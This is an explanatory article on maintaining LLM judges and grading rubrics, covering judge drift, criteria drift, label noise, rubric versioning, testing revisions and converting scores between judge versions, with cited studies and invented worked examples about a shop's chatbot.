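To find an outdated judge, a team needs fresh human labels of current outputs. Luo and Gao of Meta describe a panel of LLM judges that had evaluated business chatbots for more than a year before anyone audited it this way. The panel's T − F for failures caused by the chatbot was −0.022, so it flagged good conversations about as often as bad ones. For failures caused by missing business information, it was 0.299. Checks on the individual parts of the system had all looked acceptable.

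After repeated audits and corrections, the two figures rose to 0.550 and 0.686. Several things changed at once, so the study can't show which helped. This was also the first such audit, so the panel may have worked poorly from the start rather than become outdated.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use human feedback to decide when to revise a judge. Unlike Li, they use "judge drift" to mean that an unchanged judge comes to agree less with people because users, policies or cases have changed.

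The test used streams of 500 chatbot turns from online shopping, with human ratings from 1 to 5, and abruptly changed the mix of ratings partway through. In one setup, a language model periodically rewrote the judge's rubric using recent human ratings. The judge's error was 58% lower than with the original prompt before the shift, but 12% higher just after it. Rewriting the rubric whenever recent errors passed a limit, rather than on a fixed timetable, reduced the average error over the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47 points. Fixed anchors could not have detected this rise in error, because the judge stayed the same between revisions.

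But the test gave the judge accurate human ratings immediately, which a real team wouldn't have. The shift also changed only which conversations appeared, not how people rated them, so it is at best an indirect test of a change in taste.

### Using anchors and fresh labels together

Each check covers what the other misses. It also helps to have people label the old anchors again without seeing the earlier labels:

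| What has changed | Judge's scores on the anchors | Judge's agreement with fresh labels on current outputs | People's new labels for the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | Change | Usually changes | Same as before |
| The standard | Stay the same | Falls | Differ from the old ones |
| The model, and the judge still scores it correctly | Stay the same | Holds, and both sets of scores move together | Same as before |
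| The model, and the judge misjudges its new outputs | Stay the same | Falls | Same as before |

The judge is outdated in the second and fourth rows. The two would look alike without the last column, but they need different fixes. If the standard has changed, the rubric is wrong even for old answers. If only the outputs have changed, the rubric may still be right about old answers but lack a rule for something new, such as three pages of padding.

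The model and the grader can change at the same time, and so can the labellers. If the shop replaces its labellers with stricter ones, the results will look like a new standard. Having some of the original labellers score the anchors again helps to distinguish a change in labellers from a change in the standard.

The labels also have to be independent of the judge. In Luo and Gao's system, a reviewer labels each conversation without seeing the judge's verdict. If the reviewer and the judge disagree, a more experienced reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. The team may then correct the label, rewrite an unclear guideline or change the judge. The team keeps one fixed set of expert labels for testing new versions of the judge, and keeps renewing the others.

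Even so, the reviewers' labels eventually stopped disagreeing with the audit. Luo and Gao treat this as a sign that the audit could no longer measure the reviewers' accuracy, not as proof that the reviewers had become perfect.

Fresh labels cost more than anchors because people have to keep producing them. If a judge's agreement with people falls from 80% to 60%, a team needs about 80 labels from before the fall and 80 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard 5% significance test. If agreement falls only to 75%, the team needs about 1,100 from each period. A growing dislike of lists might cause an even smaller fall, since it affects only the answers where a list makes the difference. A team that suspects such a change will learn more by having people label matched pairs of answers, one with the list and one without, than by having them label a random sample of conversations.

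## When should a rubric change, and what should a new version contain?

If people relabel the old anchors and the labels differ, the team has a reason to review its rubric, but not yet to change it. The labellers' preferences may have changed, or they may have been tired on one of the two days. A rubric that followed every changed label would change too often for anyone to compare two chatbots with it.

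### Grading changes people's criteria

*Who Validates the Validators?*, the 2024 study that introduced the term "criteria drift", observed nine people building graders, all of whom had worked on products that use language models. They had up to 40 minutes to work with a tool called EvalGen and 100 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, one for each of 100 tweets. In each output, the model had picked out up to three well-known entities from the tweet, such as people or companies, and described each entity in a sentence.

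EvalGen had GPT-4 suggest criteria, which the participants could edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then wrote several checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as instructions for an LLM judge. While they waited, the participants gave outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched those grades.

This requires fixed criteria, but participants changed theirs as they graded. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, first marked down any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns. Another hadn't considered whether the model could write "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike" until they saw outputs with both forms.

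One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades, so those grades reflected a criterion the participant no longer held.

The researchers describe a catch-22: people need criteria to grade outputs, but they need to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. They doubt that the criteria would have stopped changing with more time, because people were adjusting them to fit the outputs, and new outputs keep coming. But the study covered only nine people doing one small task for less than an hour, so it doesn't show whether criteria keep changing in a team that has graded the same product for months. It does suggest that a rubric written before anyone has read the outputs will soon need a second version. One participant thought the tool should force everybody to look at 20 examples first.

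Relaxing the proper-noun rule from "all" to "most" also carries a risk. The change may reflect a better understanding of the task, or the participants may have got used to the model's mistakes. The grades look the same either way. If the participants had only got used to the mistakes, a better model that got every entity right would score no higher for it.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) had experts, ordinary users and five language models write criteria for nutrition and maths teaching, first from the prompt alone and then after reading an output. The criteria changed between the two stages, and in the second stage all three groups based theirs on what the output already contained. The researchers warn that relying on language models alone could fit the criteria to a flawed response. A team can guard against this by keeping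 the criteria it wrote before reading any outputs and asking for a reason whenever the later ones are looser.

### A changed answer may be noise

People also change their answers when their criteria haven't changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* measures this in moral choices rather than ratings of chatbot replies. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session, with the order shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions over up to two weeks.

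On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were less consistent when each patient had several points in their favour. A developer who has people relabel close pairs of chatbot answers should therefore expect a fair number of labels to change even if people's preferences haven't.

Models trained on the answers of the 153 least consistent participants mostly got worse at predicting those people's later answers. Constant noise would have made these people equally hard to predict throughout, so something had probably changed, though it may only have been their attention.

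Over the sessions, the more consistent participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients. They may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers, or they may have grown tired and stopped reading the details, in which case their earlier answers are better. The researchers conclude that developers need to collect people's reasons as well, since the choices alone fit both explanations.

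The shop can at least measure the noise by asking customers the same questions twice in one afternoon. In an invented example, it shows customers 100 pairs of replies, each with one reply that has a bulleted list and one in prose, and their choices are evenly split. When it shows the same customers the same pairs a year later, 22 labels change, 18 from the list to the prose and 4 the other way. In the same-afternoon test, 8 labels change, 4 in each direction.

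Because the old labels were evenly split, noise should move about as many labels towards lists as away from them. It would produce a split as uneven as 18 to 4 less than once in 200 times. The shop can be fairly confident that its customers like lists less than they did. (It should let them grade a practice batch before the afternoon test, since EvalGen's users changed their criteria in under an hour.)

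### Somebody has to set the standard

After those changes, customers prefer the prose in 64 pairs and the list in 36. This result isn't enough to decide which format the shop should use, because its returns manager may know that customers make fewer mistakes when the conditions are in a list, even if they enjoy reading it less.

What a new version should contain depends partly on whom the shop asks. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, experts wrote criteria about facts and preventing misconceptions, while ordinary users cared more about usability and presentation. The language models mostly wrote low-level checks on whether the output followed the instructions. A rubric based only on customers' choices could therefore give style more weight than the returns manager would.

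More labels won't settle a disagreement about what a criterion means. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, two participants ended up with the same code, which checked the output for the "#" symbol. The code matched the grades of one participant, who accepted "Nike" without the symbol, but not those of the other, who wanted no part of a hashtag in the output. If the two worked for the same company, someone would have to choose which standard to use.

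OpenAI makes such choices in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group from many departments approves the final version. Changes usually come from public feedback, problems found during development, new policies, or new capabilities and products.

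A new policy is reason enough to change a rubric, even without evidence that anyone's taste has changed. OpenAI's old labels became outdated when it decided to replace hard refusals with safer, more helpful answers. New capabilities can also make a rule pointless. The Model Spec used to advise models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation, but OpenAI says its current models learn this in training. In a rubric, that advice would be a saturated criterion.

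The shop therefore has good reason to write a new version if its policy has changed, or if its outputs have changed in a way the rubric doesn't cover. It also has good reason if new labels have shifted by more than the noise and the person responsible for the standard agrees with the shift. Without that person's agreement, the standard would just follow the preferences of the most recent labellers.

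### What a version should record

A rubric's scores depend on how it is applied as well as on its text. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested checklists of yes-or-no questions, with Claude models as judges. One checklist passed 5.6% of correct reports when a report had to meet every check, and 69.4% when it could miss one. On another dataset, ten checks passed 41.2% of the responses that people had judged faithful to their sources. When the same judge read the same ten checks as a single paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75.0%.

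A version therefore has to include everything that turns an answer into a score, along with enough history for a later editor to understand it:

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The full rubric, with points or weights | A summary of the changes isn't enough to reproduce old scores |
| The judge model and its dated snapshot | New weights can change the scores |
| The complete prompt | Layout matters as well as wording |
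| Sampling settings, and how many times the judge scores each answer | A judge may give the same answer a different score on a second try |
| The aggregation rule and any pass mark | Allowing one missed check can turn most failures into passes |
| The anchor set | The next version has to score the same answers, so that the team can link the two sets of scores |
| The date and source of the labels | They show whose standard the rubric follows, and from when |
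| The reason for the change, and who approved it | A later editor can judge whether the reason still holds |
| Styles no longer rewarded | A deleted criterion leaves no trace in the new rubric |

A new version of a rubric has to specify the pass mark and the judge together, because some judges give top marks more readily than others. When Asgari and colleagues replaced the checklist with general ratings from 1 to 5 and passed only reports with top marks, Claude Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

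Teams are most likely to leave out the last row of the table, the list of retired styles. If version 2 has no line about bulleted lists, next year's editor may put it back, thinking somebody forgot it. The old preference can also survive elsewhere, as goblins did in OpenAI's fine-tuning data, and people can use the list to search for it. The list should also state whether the new version penalises each style or ignores it.

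Asgari and colleagues recommend recording whether each check came from a person, a set of labels or a language model. They also mention Rulers, a method that freezes a rubric together with a hash, a short code calculated from the text. Changing even one comma changes the hash, so nobody can edit an old version unnoticed.

The shop's record for version 2 might look like this, with invented details:

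| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 2, in use from 1 September 2026; replaces version 1 |
| Removed | 1 point for an apology, 2 for a bulleted list |
| Added | 2 points for answering in the first sentence |
| Unchanged | 2 points for coverage, up to 5 for correctness |
| Judge | Same dated model and settings as version 1; one score per reply; full prompt attached |
| Total | Points added up and divided by 9 (10 in version 1) |
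| Anchors | 120 replies, half of them in the old style; version 1 labels kept |
| Labels | Three customers per reply, August 2026; returns manager checked correctness |
| Reason | Customers now prefer prose in 64 of 100 matched pairs; they were evenly split a year ago |
| No longer rewarded | Apologies and lists. Neither loses points |
| Known gap | No penalty for padding |
| Approved by | Head of customer service |

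A hosted judge may change even if its dated name stays the same, so the shop should also keep the scores the judge gave the anchors on the day the version took effect.

### What OpenAI publishes about its versions

The Model Spec is a good public example of dated versions. OpenAI (2025) keeps the version of 27 October 2025 at a separate web address, so readers can still see what it required at the time. The company also released the source text on GitHub, which tracks every change to a file, and said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it planned to publish later versions there.

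OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise the changes. The 12 September 2025 entry records the new refusal style, and the 18 August 2026 entry mentions the removal of outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning models. The notes also list style changes in the models themselves. In March 2026, OpenAI reduced teasers such as "If you want…" in GPT-5.3 Instant's replies, and in May it gave GPT-5.5 Instant "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". These entries are close to a public list of unwanted styles, but OpenAI doesn't say there whether it changed a grader to remove them.

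The Model Spec deliberately leaves out graders. OpenAI says the document describes the behaviour it wants from models, not its training methods, because the methods may change while the goal stays the same. Readers can therefore look up what behaviour OpenAI wanted in October 2025, but not which reward model or rubric it was using.

The Model Spec's dates aren't a reliable guide to when the reward changed either. OpenAI says it usually writes the document for behaviour up to three months ahead. But it added the new refusal style in September 2025, a month after launching GPT-5, which it had already trained to respond that way. Anyone who used the Model Spec to date the change in the reward would put it too late.

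OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals* come closer to a versioned grader. Guo and Wolfe (2026) introduced them on OpenAI's alignment blog to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. The evals' instructions include the sampling settings. Each model answers each prompt 20 times, and the grader scores every answer five times and takes the median. According to the instructions, exact scores may not be reproducible because the test has to skip some prompts for older models, but the ranking of models should be more stable.

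When OpenAI used these evaluations to compare its models over time, newer models followed the Model Spec better. OpenAI believes most of the improvement is real, but attributes a small part to judging older models by more recent policies. Those models may have followed the rules that applied when OpenAI trained them. A chart of these results should show the version of the standard next to each model's name.

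### Testing what a revision changes

Even a fully documented edit can make a rubric worse. According to *When Rubrics Backfire* (2026), edits that pass the usual benchmark checks have cut judges' accuracy in the intended domain by up to 27.9%.

Asgari and colleagues show how much the content of a rubric matters. They invented 12 cloud computing systems with known security problems and wrote reports on them, some correct and some with a deliberate flaw. A judge compared each report with the facts. It passed 95.8% of the correct reports when it used six checks per system written by a researcher, but 4.2% when it used 12 written by Claude Opus. The judge rejected every flawed report with either checklist.

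Changing the judge made little difference. Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus all passed between 95.8% and 100% of the correct reports with the first checklist, and at most 4.2% with the second. Nearly all the harmful checks in the second checklist were for something the task didn't require, such as advice on how to fix the problem. Less obvious mistakes also add up. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good answers independently, only about 60% of good answers pass all ten.

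These were three recent models from one company, answering fairly simple questions. A weak judge can still grade poorly with a good rubric, as GPT-4o-mini did in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. But if a capable judge seems much too strict, the checklist is the first thing to check.

A checklist can have high accuracy even when it rejects most good answers. One of the generated checklists passed only 5.6% of correct reports but caught 98.6% of flawed ones. On a test set with nine flawed reports for every correct one, this checklist would be right 89% of the time. A team should therefore measure separately how many good answers pass and how many bad ones fail.

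### Crediting and blaming each check

To find out which checks are responsible, Asgari and colleagues divide each failure equally among the checks that caused it. If F is the set of checks that an answer fails, and |F| is the number of checks in it, then

share of each check in F = 1 / |F|

and every other check gets 0. The shares count as credit if people labelled the answer bad, and as blame if they labelled it good.

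This is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a result among the members of a team. If we add the checks to an empty rubric in a random order, each check in F is equally likely to be the first to make the answer fail, so each gets an equal share. The formula applies only when an answer has to meet every check.

Suppose the shop turns its rubric into four checks of this kind but forgets to remove the one for lists. It tries them on six replies:

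| Reply | Label | Checks it fails | Share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad | Deadline | 1 credit |
| 2 | Bad | Deadline, list | ½ credit |
| 3 | Bad | Conditions, first sentence | ½ credit |
| 4 | Good | List | 1 blame |
| 5 | Good | List, first sentence | ½ blame |
| 6 | Good | None | – |

The deadline check has 1.5 credits and no blame, and it is the only check that catches reply 1. The list check has half a credit and 1.5 blame. If the shop deletes the list check, reply 4 passes, as it should, and reply 2 still fails because of its deadline. Reply 5 keeps failing until someone also looks at the first-sentence check.

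The shop has to delete checks that look redundant one at a time and recalculate after each deletion. It could drop either the conditions check or the first-sentence check and still catch reply 3, but if it dropped both, it would miss that reply. A check with no credit may still be essential. For example, a check for private information will score zero if none of the labelled replies reveals a customer's address.

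The result also depends on the age of the labels, because old labels can make outdated checks look useful. For example, labellers who liked lists might have marked reply 4 as bad, and the list check would then have earned a full credit for catching it.

### When a language model revises the rubric

When Asgari and colleagues had language models review rubrics for gaps and unclear wording over four rounds, the models made good rubrics much worse.

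The researcher's checklist passed 97.2% of correct reports in this test. Claude Opus added requirements to it until only 5.6% passed in one run and 11.1% in another. Haiku's final version also passed 5.6%, and Sonnet's passed 63.9%. The most common additions were requirements to give advice on fixing the security problems, which the task did not require.

The researchers also started from a checklist that Opus had corrected using 36 labelled reports. It included an open question about whether the report covered every other real weakness. Opus deleted that question from nearly every checklist, calling it vague in one note. At first, the checklists caught every report with an unexpected omission, but after four rounds they caught 25% in one run and 8.3% in the other. In all the experiments on security reports, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had each caught a flawed report that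 no other check caught, and only 2 had contributed to failing a correct report.

The results were similar with real human labels. On a dataset of answers and summaries based on source documents, a checklist corrected with labels passed 71.4% of the faithful responses. After one round of review by Opus, the checklist passed 46.4%. Opus had removed an exemption for small inaccuracies that, according to the labels, people didn't mind.

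Having a model write its own test cases didn't help. In one experiment, the judge's verdicts matched the intended ones on at least 71 of 72 invented reports, but the checklist still failed 94% of the real correct reports. The model had written the "correct" test reports to its own standard, including the unnecessary advice. Revising the checklist once using the 36 labelled reports raised the pass rate from 5.6% to more than 80%.

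Asgari and colleagues infer that a rubric revised by the same family of models it grades can absorb that family's standard. Training on it would then reward a model for agreeing with other models in its family. They didn't train a model to test this, and all their revisers were Claude models, so revisers from other families may drift in different directions. This kind of revision could also preserve an outdated style. A model trained on version 1 of the shop's rubric has learned to apologise. If the shop asks it to look for gaps in version 2, it may well suggest checking whether the reply acknowledges the customer's inconvenience.

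The researchers had the most success when they accepted or rejected each change separately. They kept any check that was the only one to catch a bad answer, and rejected any new check that failed a good answer. They also froze every check that came from a person or from labels. With these rules, nine of ten series of revisions stayed within 5 percentage points of their starting quality on systems that the rules hadn't been fitted to. A simpler test, which accepted a whole revision if results on a small labelled set barely changed, accepted a revision that cut the pass rate of correct reports elsewhere from 95.8% to 70.8%.

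But freezing the checks that came from people would also preserve outdated ones, such as the criteria for apologies and lists that the shop's managers wrote. The freeze is useful against automatic edits, but someone with authority over the standard still has to be able to retire a check by hand.

### A release test

Before using a new version, the shop should test it on the shop's own recent conversations as well as on any public benchmark. The labels for those conversations must follow the current standard. Version 2 would have scored badly against labels from version 1's time, because it was written to grade differently.

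Suppose a manager asks a language model to make version 2 more precise. It replaces "answers in the first sentence" with "says yes or no in the first sentence", and the shop tests the result as version 3. The numbers are invented:

| Agreement with human labels | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark, 1,000 replies | 82% | 83% |
| The shop's own cases, 200 replies | 80% | 68% |

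The new wording does no harm on the benchmark because most of its questions are yes-or-no. But the shop's customers also write things like "My kettle arrived cracked", and a good reply to that starts with what to do next. On the shop's own cases, version 3 misgrades 30 replies that version 2 graded correctly, and corrects 6 of version 2's mistakes. If the two versions were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests.

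Agreement across all 1,200 replies falls only from 81.7% to 80.5%, so pooling them would almost hide the damage. The shop rejects version 3 and keeps version 2. It files the rejected wording with the 30 replies it misgraded, in case someone suggests it again.

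## How can scores from different grader versions be compared?

The shop could compare versions 2 and 3 of its rubric because both had graded the same replies. Comparing the chatbot's scores from last year and this year is harder if a different judge produced each one. The usual solution is linking, in which both judges score the same set of responses, such as the anchors, and the team tries to convert one scale into the other.

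Sometimes an old judge's scores can't be converted for comparison with a new judge's. In their October 2026 paper, Zhang and Yang describe three ways a new judge can differ from the old one, and only one of them lets a team convert its old scores and keep using them.

### Shifted, reordered or collapsed scores

Suppose the old judge gave five responses 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 points out of 10. Here are three possible replacements, with invented scores:

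| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| New judge, scale shifted | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| New judge, order changed | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| New judge, scores collapsed | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the scale has shifted, the team can add 1 to every new score to get the old ones back. The judge that changed the order has the same average as the judge with the shifted scale, but it ranks E last, while the old judge ranked it first. Adding 1 would correct the average but leave E at 4 instead of 8. The judge with collapsed scores has a higher average, but its scores no longer show which response is better. Anyone who saw only the averages would think that two of the new judges had become equally strict and the third more lenient.

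Zhang and Yang treat a judge as a function that turns a response into a score:

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ + b)

Each z is the judge's assessment of the response on one criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and each w is that criterion's weight. Changing the weights relative to one another can change the order of the responses. The number b raises or lowers every total, so changing it shifts the scale. The function g turns each total into a mark without changing the order, but if g becomes nearly flat, different totals get the same mark.

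A change in the weights is the hardest to correct for. Suppose the shop's old judge gives equal weight to correctness and style. One reply gets 8 for correctness and 4 for style, another gets 4 and 8, and both end up with 6. A new judge gives three-quarters of the weight to correctness, so the replies now get 7 and 5. No conversion from old scores to new ones can work here, because it would have to turn 6 into both 7 and 5. Zhang and Yang prove that an order-preserving conversion exists if every weight has changed by the same factor. If the responses are varied enough, this is the only case in which one exists.

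This is a problem for anyone replacing an outdated judge, because the new judge is often meant to give style less weight relative to substance, which changes the proportions.

Each kind of change needs a different remedy. If only the scale has shifted, the team can calibrate by converting the scores. If the order has changed, the team has to re-score the old responses with the new judge or keep using the old judge. If the scores have collapsed, the team should withhold the new judge, because collapsed scores can't be converted.

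### Three upgrades tested

Zhang and Yang ran a preregistered study to test whether newer judges are harsher, as many people expect. At each stage, they fixed their prompts, measures and analysis code before collecting scores. Old and new versions of three open-weight models scored research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions, for which the researchers also had human reviewers' verdicts. They ran the models themselves, so only the weights changed between versions.

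The table gives the results on the main pool of 220 proposals (300 for Mistral). The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores are spread.

| Upgrade | Average score | Top 30% replaced | Pairs tied under the new judge | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 18% | Scale |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD harsher, but perhaps no change | 39% | 26% | Order |
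| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 86% | Collapse |

Qwen's shift was almost the same on a separate set of 48 anchors, at 0.31 SD. Gemma seemed 0.30 SD harsher on the anchors, but that result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and its shift was much smaller in the main pool.

The new version of Gemma scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 SD lower than the old version did and the strongest third 0.43 SD higher, so the changes largely cancelled out in its average. The new version was also much better than the old one at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. Of the six judges, it agreed most with the human reviewers about soundness, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.29–0.35 for the others. A change in how a grader ranks proposals can therefore be an improvement, and converting the new scores back to the old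 scale would be a mistake even if it were possible.

The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It had still processed their content, since it wrote specific comments on each one and, when asked only to list defects, found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in scores. When the same model reviewed computer code, no single score accounted for more than 31% of its ratings. Teams therefore have to test a new judge with their own prompt and material.

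The collapse in Mistral's scores is not in doubt, but the 59% turnover in its top group is less certain. When almost every proposal has the same score, the top 30% depends mostly on how the software breaks ties. The old Mistral was also erratic. When it scored the same proposals a second time, 38% of its top 30% changed. In an appendix, Zhang and Yang put the turnover for the three upgrades at 34–52%, which doesn't match the 59% in their main results. There, Mistral's turnover is only about 14 percentage points above the average turnover from running each version twice.

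The researchers also considered whether the gap between versions came from extra knowledge in the new ones. They gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same factual notes about each proposal, which narrowed the gap by only 0.06 SD. General background notes with no information about the proposal narrowed it at least as much. Adding information to the prompt is therefore unlikely to make two versions agree.

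### A check before switching judges

Zhang and Yang propose a check that takes about 200 calls to the judges. It uses anchors from the team's own field, including some known to be good and some known to be flawed, and asks these questions in order:

1. Have the scores collapsed? If more than half are the same, or if good and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 SD, the team shouldn't use the new judge.
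2. Has the order changed? If the two judges' rankings agree less with each other than each judge's rankings agree when it scores the anchors again, the team should re-score the old responses or keep the old judge.
3. Has the scale shifted? If the two judges disagree about whether more than 10% of the anchors pass, the team should calibrate.

The check measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, τ is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For the reordered scores in the invented example, τ is (4 − 6) / 10 = −0.2.

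The share of identical scores is a better sign of collapse than the gap between good and flawed anchors. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the anchors, the gap triggered a warning about Mistral in only 51% of samples.

Zhang and Yang chose these limits after seeing most of their data, so the three open-weight upgrades are not a fair test of the limits. They then tried the check on two pairs of hosted models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD harsher than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, while DeepSeek's larger V4 model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its smaller one. The check recommended calibration in both cases.

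For the GPT models, the researchers also scored the main pool and found a shift of 0.73 SD, larger than the anchors had indicated. The models' pass decisions differed on 33% of the proposals, compared with 12.5% of the anchors. Converting the scores using the anchors reduced the disagreement on proposals to 19%.

The question about order can also be hard to apply. On the anchors, the τ between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 0.85, lower than the 0.89 and 0.92 the models reached with themselves when they scored the same anchors again. The two Qwen versions also agreed less with each other than with themselves. Taken literally, the rule called for re-scoring after both upgrades, but Zhang and Yang treat them as cases for calibration. Most upgrades probably shift the scale and change some of the order, so the right response depends on how a team uses the scores.

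Calibration may be good enough for a chart of average scores. A simple conversion fitted to 40 randomly chosen proposals typically removed about three-quarters of the difference between the two Qwen versions' average scores. But even a conversion fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in score differences between proposals, so a team that uses a judge to pick winners needs to re-score the candidates.

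Switching to a new judge may not require re-scoring every proposal. In a simulation with Qwen, using the old scores to predict the new judge's top 30% correctly identified about 78% of it. Re-scoring 80 to 150 proposals and estimating the rest raised the match to 90–94%.

Calibration failed for Gemma even when the aim was only to correct the average. In 77% of attempts with 80 proposals, it missed the researchers' target of removing two-thirds of the gap. An earlier conversion based on 24 anchors did far worse, partly because the old Gemma had scored every anchor between 6 and 8, so there was no evidence for how to convert a score of 3. A team should choose anchors that cover the whole range of scores, including some bad responses.

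The new judge's prompt should also not include the old scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies judges whose prompt includes an earlier score and concludes that this makes the new score less independent. The prompts with an earlier score also included an attempt number, so the score may not explain the whole effect. If the shop includes version 1's scores in the prompt when it re-scores its anchors, the two versions may look more alike than they are.

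### What exam boards already know

Exam boards have long had to compare marks from different examiners and different papers. They use the term "severity" for an examiner's tendency to mark low or high, and "equating" for converting marks from one scale to another.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a standard model from educational testing to LLM judges. It gives the chance that a response gets at least k points:

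P(score of k or more) = sigmoid(a × (quality − thresholdₖ))

The threshold is the quality at which a response has an even chance of getting *k* points or more, and *a* is how sharply the judge separates better work from worse. With *a* = 1, a response of quality 1 has a 50% chance of getting at least *k* points from a judge whose threshold is 1, but only a 27% chance from a stricter judge whose threshold is 2. Raising every threshold by the same amount makes a judge more severe without changing which responses it tends to score higher.

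*LLM Judges as Raters*, a single-author preprint from August 2026, uses a related model that also allows for the difficulty of each criterion. It covers 2,377 student essays and 12 judges. On the 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian exam marked from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below. Yet the judges' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't change when a judge takes the same number of points off every essay, so a team that looks only at correlation can't detect severity.

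The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays:

| Old and new judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and their direction was unpredictable, even between successive versions of Sonnet. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' average score would fall by 133 points with no change in their writing.

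Detecting such a shift takes fairly few essays. If both versions score the same 20 essays, a standard test on the differences has at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. The 19-point shift needs about 100 essays. The differences between versions vary from essay to essay, with an SD of 47 to 104 points depending on the pair of versions, so an average over 20 essays is uncertain by roughly 11 to 23 points, which can easily hide a 19-point shift.

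Correcting the shift takes human scores for some of the essays. The audit converts each judge's scores to the human scale, which also makes two judges comparable with each other. It tries three common methods:

- Mean offset adds the same number of points to every score, so that the judge's average matches the human one.
- Linear equating also matches the spread. The converted score is human average + (human SD / judge SD) × (judge's score − judge's average).
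- Equipercentile equating matches ranks. A score higher than 84% of the judge's scores becomes the score that is higher than 84% of the human ones.

In an invented example, a judge's scores average 450 with an SD of 100, and human scores average 600 with an SD of 180. A mean offset adds the 150-point difference to every judge score, so a 550 becomes 700. Linear equating converts the same 550 to 780, because 550 is one SD above the judge's average and 780 is one SD above the human average.

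A mean offset based on 100 human-scored essays for each version of Sonnet reduced the false 133-point decline to 0.1 points on average. In a single use, the remaining error would be within about 13 points 95% of the time.

For individual essays, the judges' typical error (the root mean square error) was 191 points before calibration, 160 after a mean offset and 154 after linear equating. Equipercentile equating did worse, at 178, because it has more to estimate from the same 100 essays and overfits them. A mean offset based on only 10 human-scored essays brought the error down to 167, so scoring more essays adds little. None of the methods can remove a judge's disagreement with people about which essay is better.

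This matters most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of essays. A mean offset reduced this to 10%, but 16% then wrongly passed. About a quarter of students would still get the wrong result, even though the judge's average score was right.

These tests of remedies were exploratory because the audit's preregistered plan did not include them. The human scores came from websites where students practise for the exam, and each essay had only one set of scores, so some of the remaining error may come from the human markers.

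A conversion also applies only to the rubric it was made with. When the judges gave the ENEM essays a single overall mark instead of marks for five skills, their severity changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 human SDs. The shop should therefore store each conversion with the two versions it connects and use it only for those. It should also make the conversion while the old judge is still available, since a provider may withdraw a judge, as happened with Sonnet 4 during the audit.

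### Version breaks in public measures

Public rankings of AI models have the same problem, although they usually change their tasks along with their graders. The company Artificial Analysis combines several evaluations into one score, its Intelligence Index. In September 2026 two of the leading models appeared to get much worse:

| Model | Index v4.1.1 | Index v4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
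| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 |

The figure of 61 comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page. Both models scored lower because the index had become harder, not because they had got worse, and they also changed places. One model lost 12 points and the other 8, so adding a fixed number of points to the new scores can't restore the old ones.

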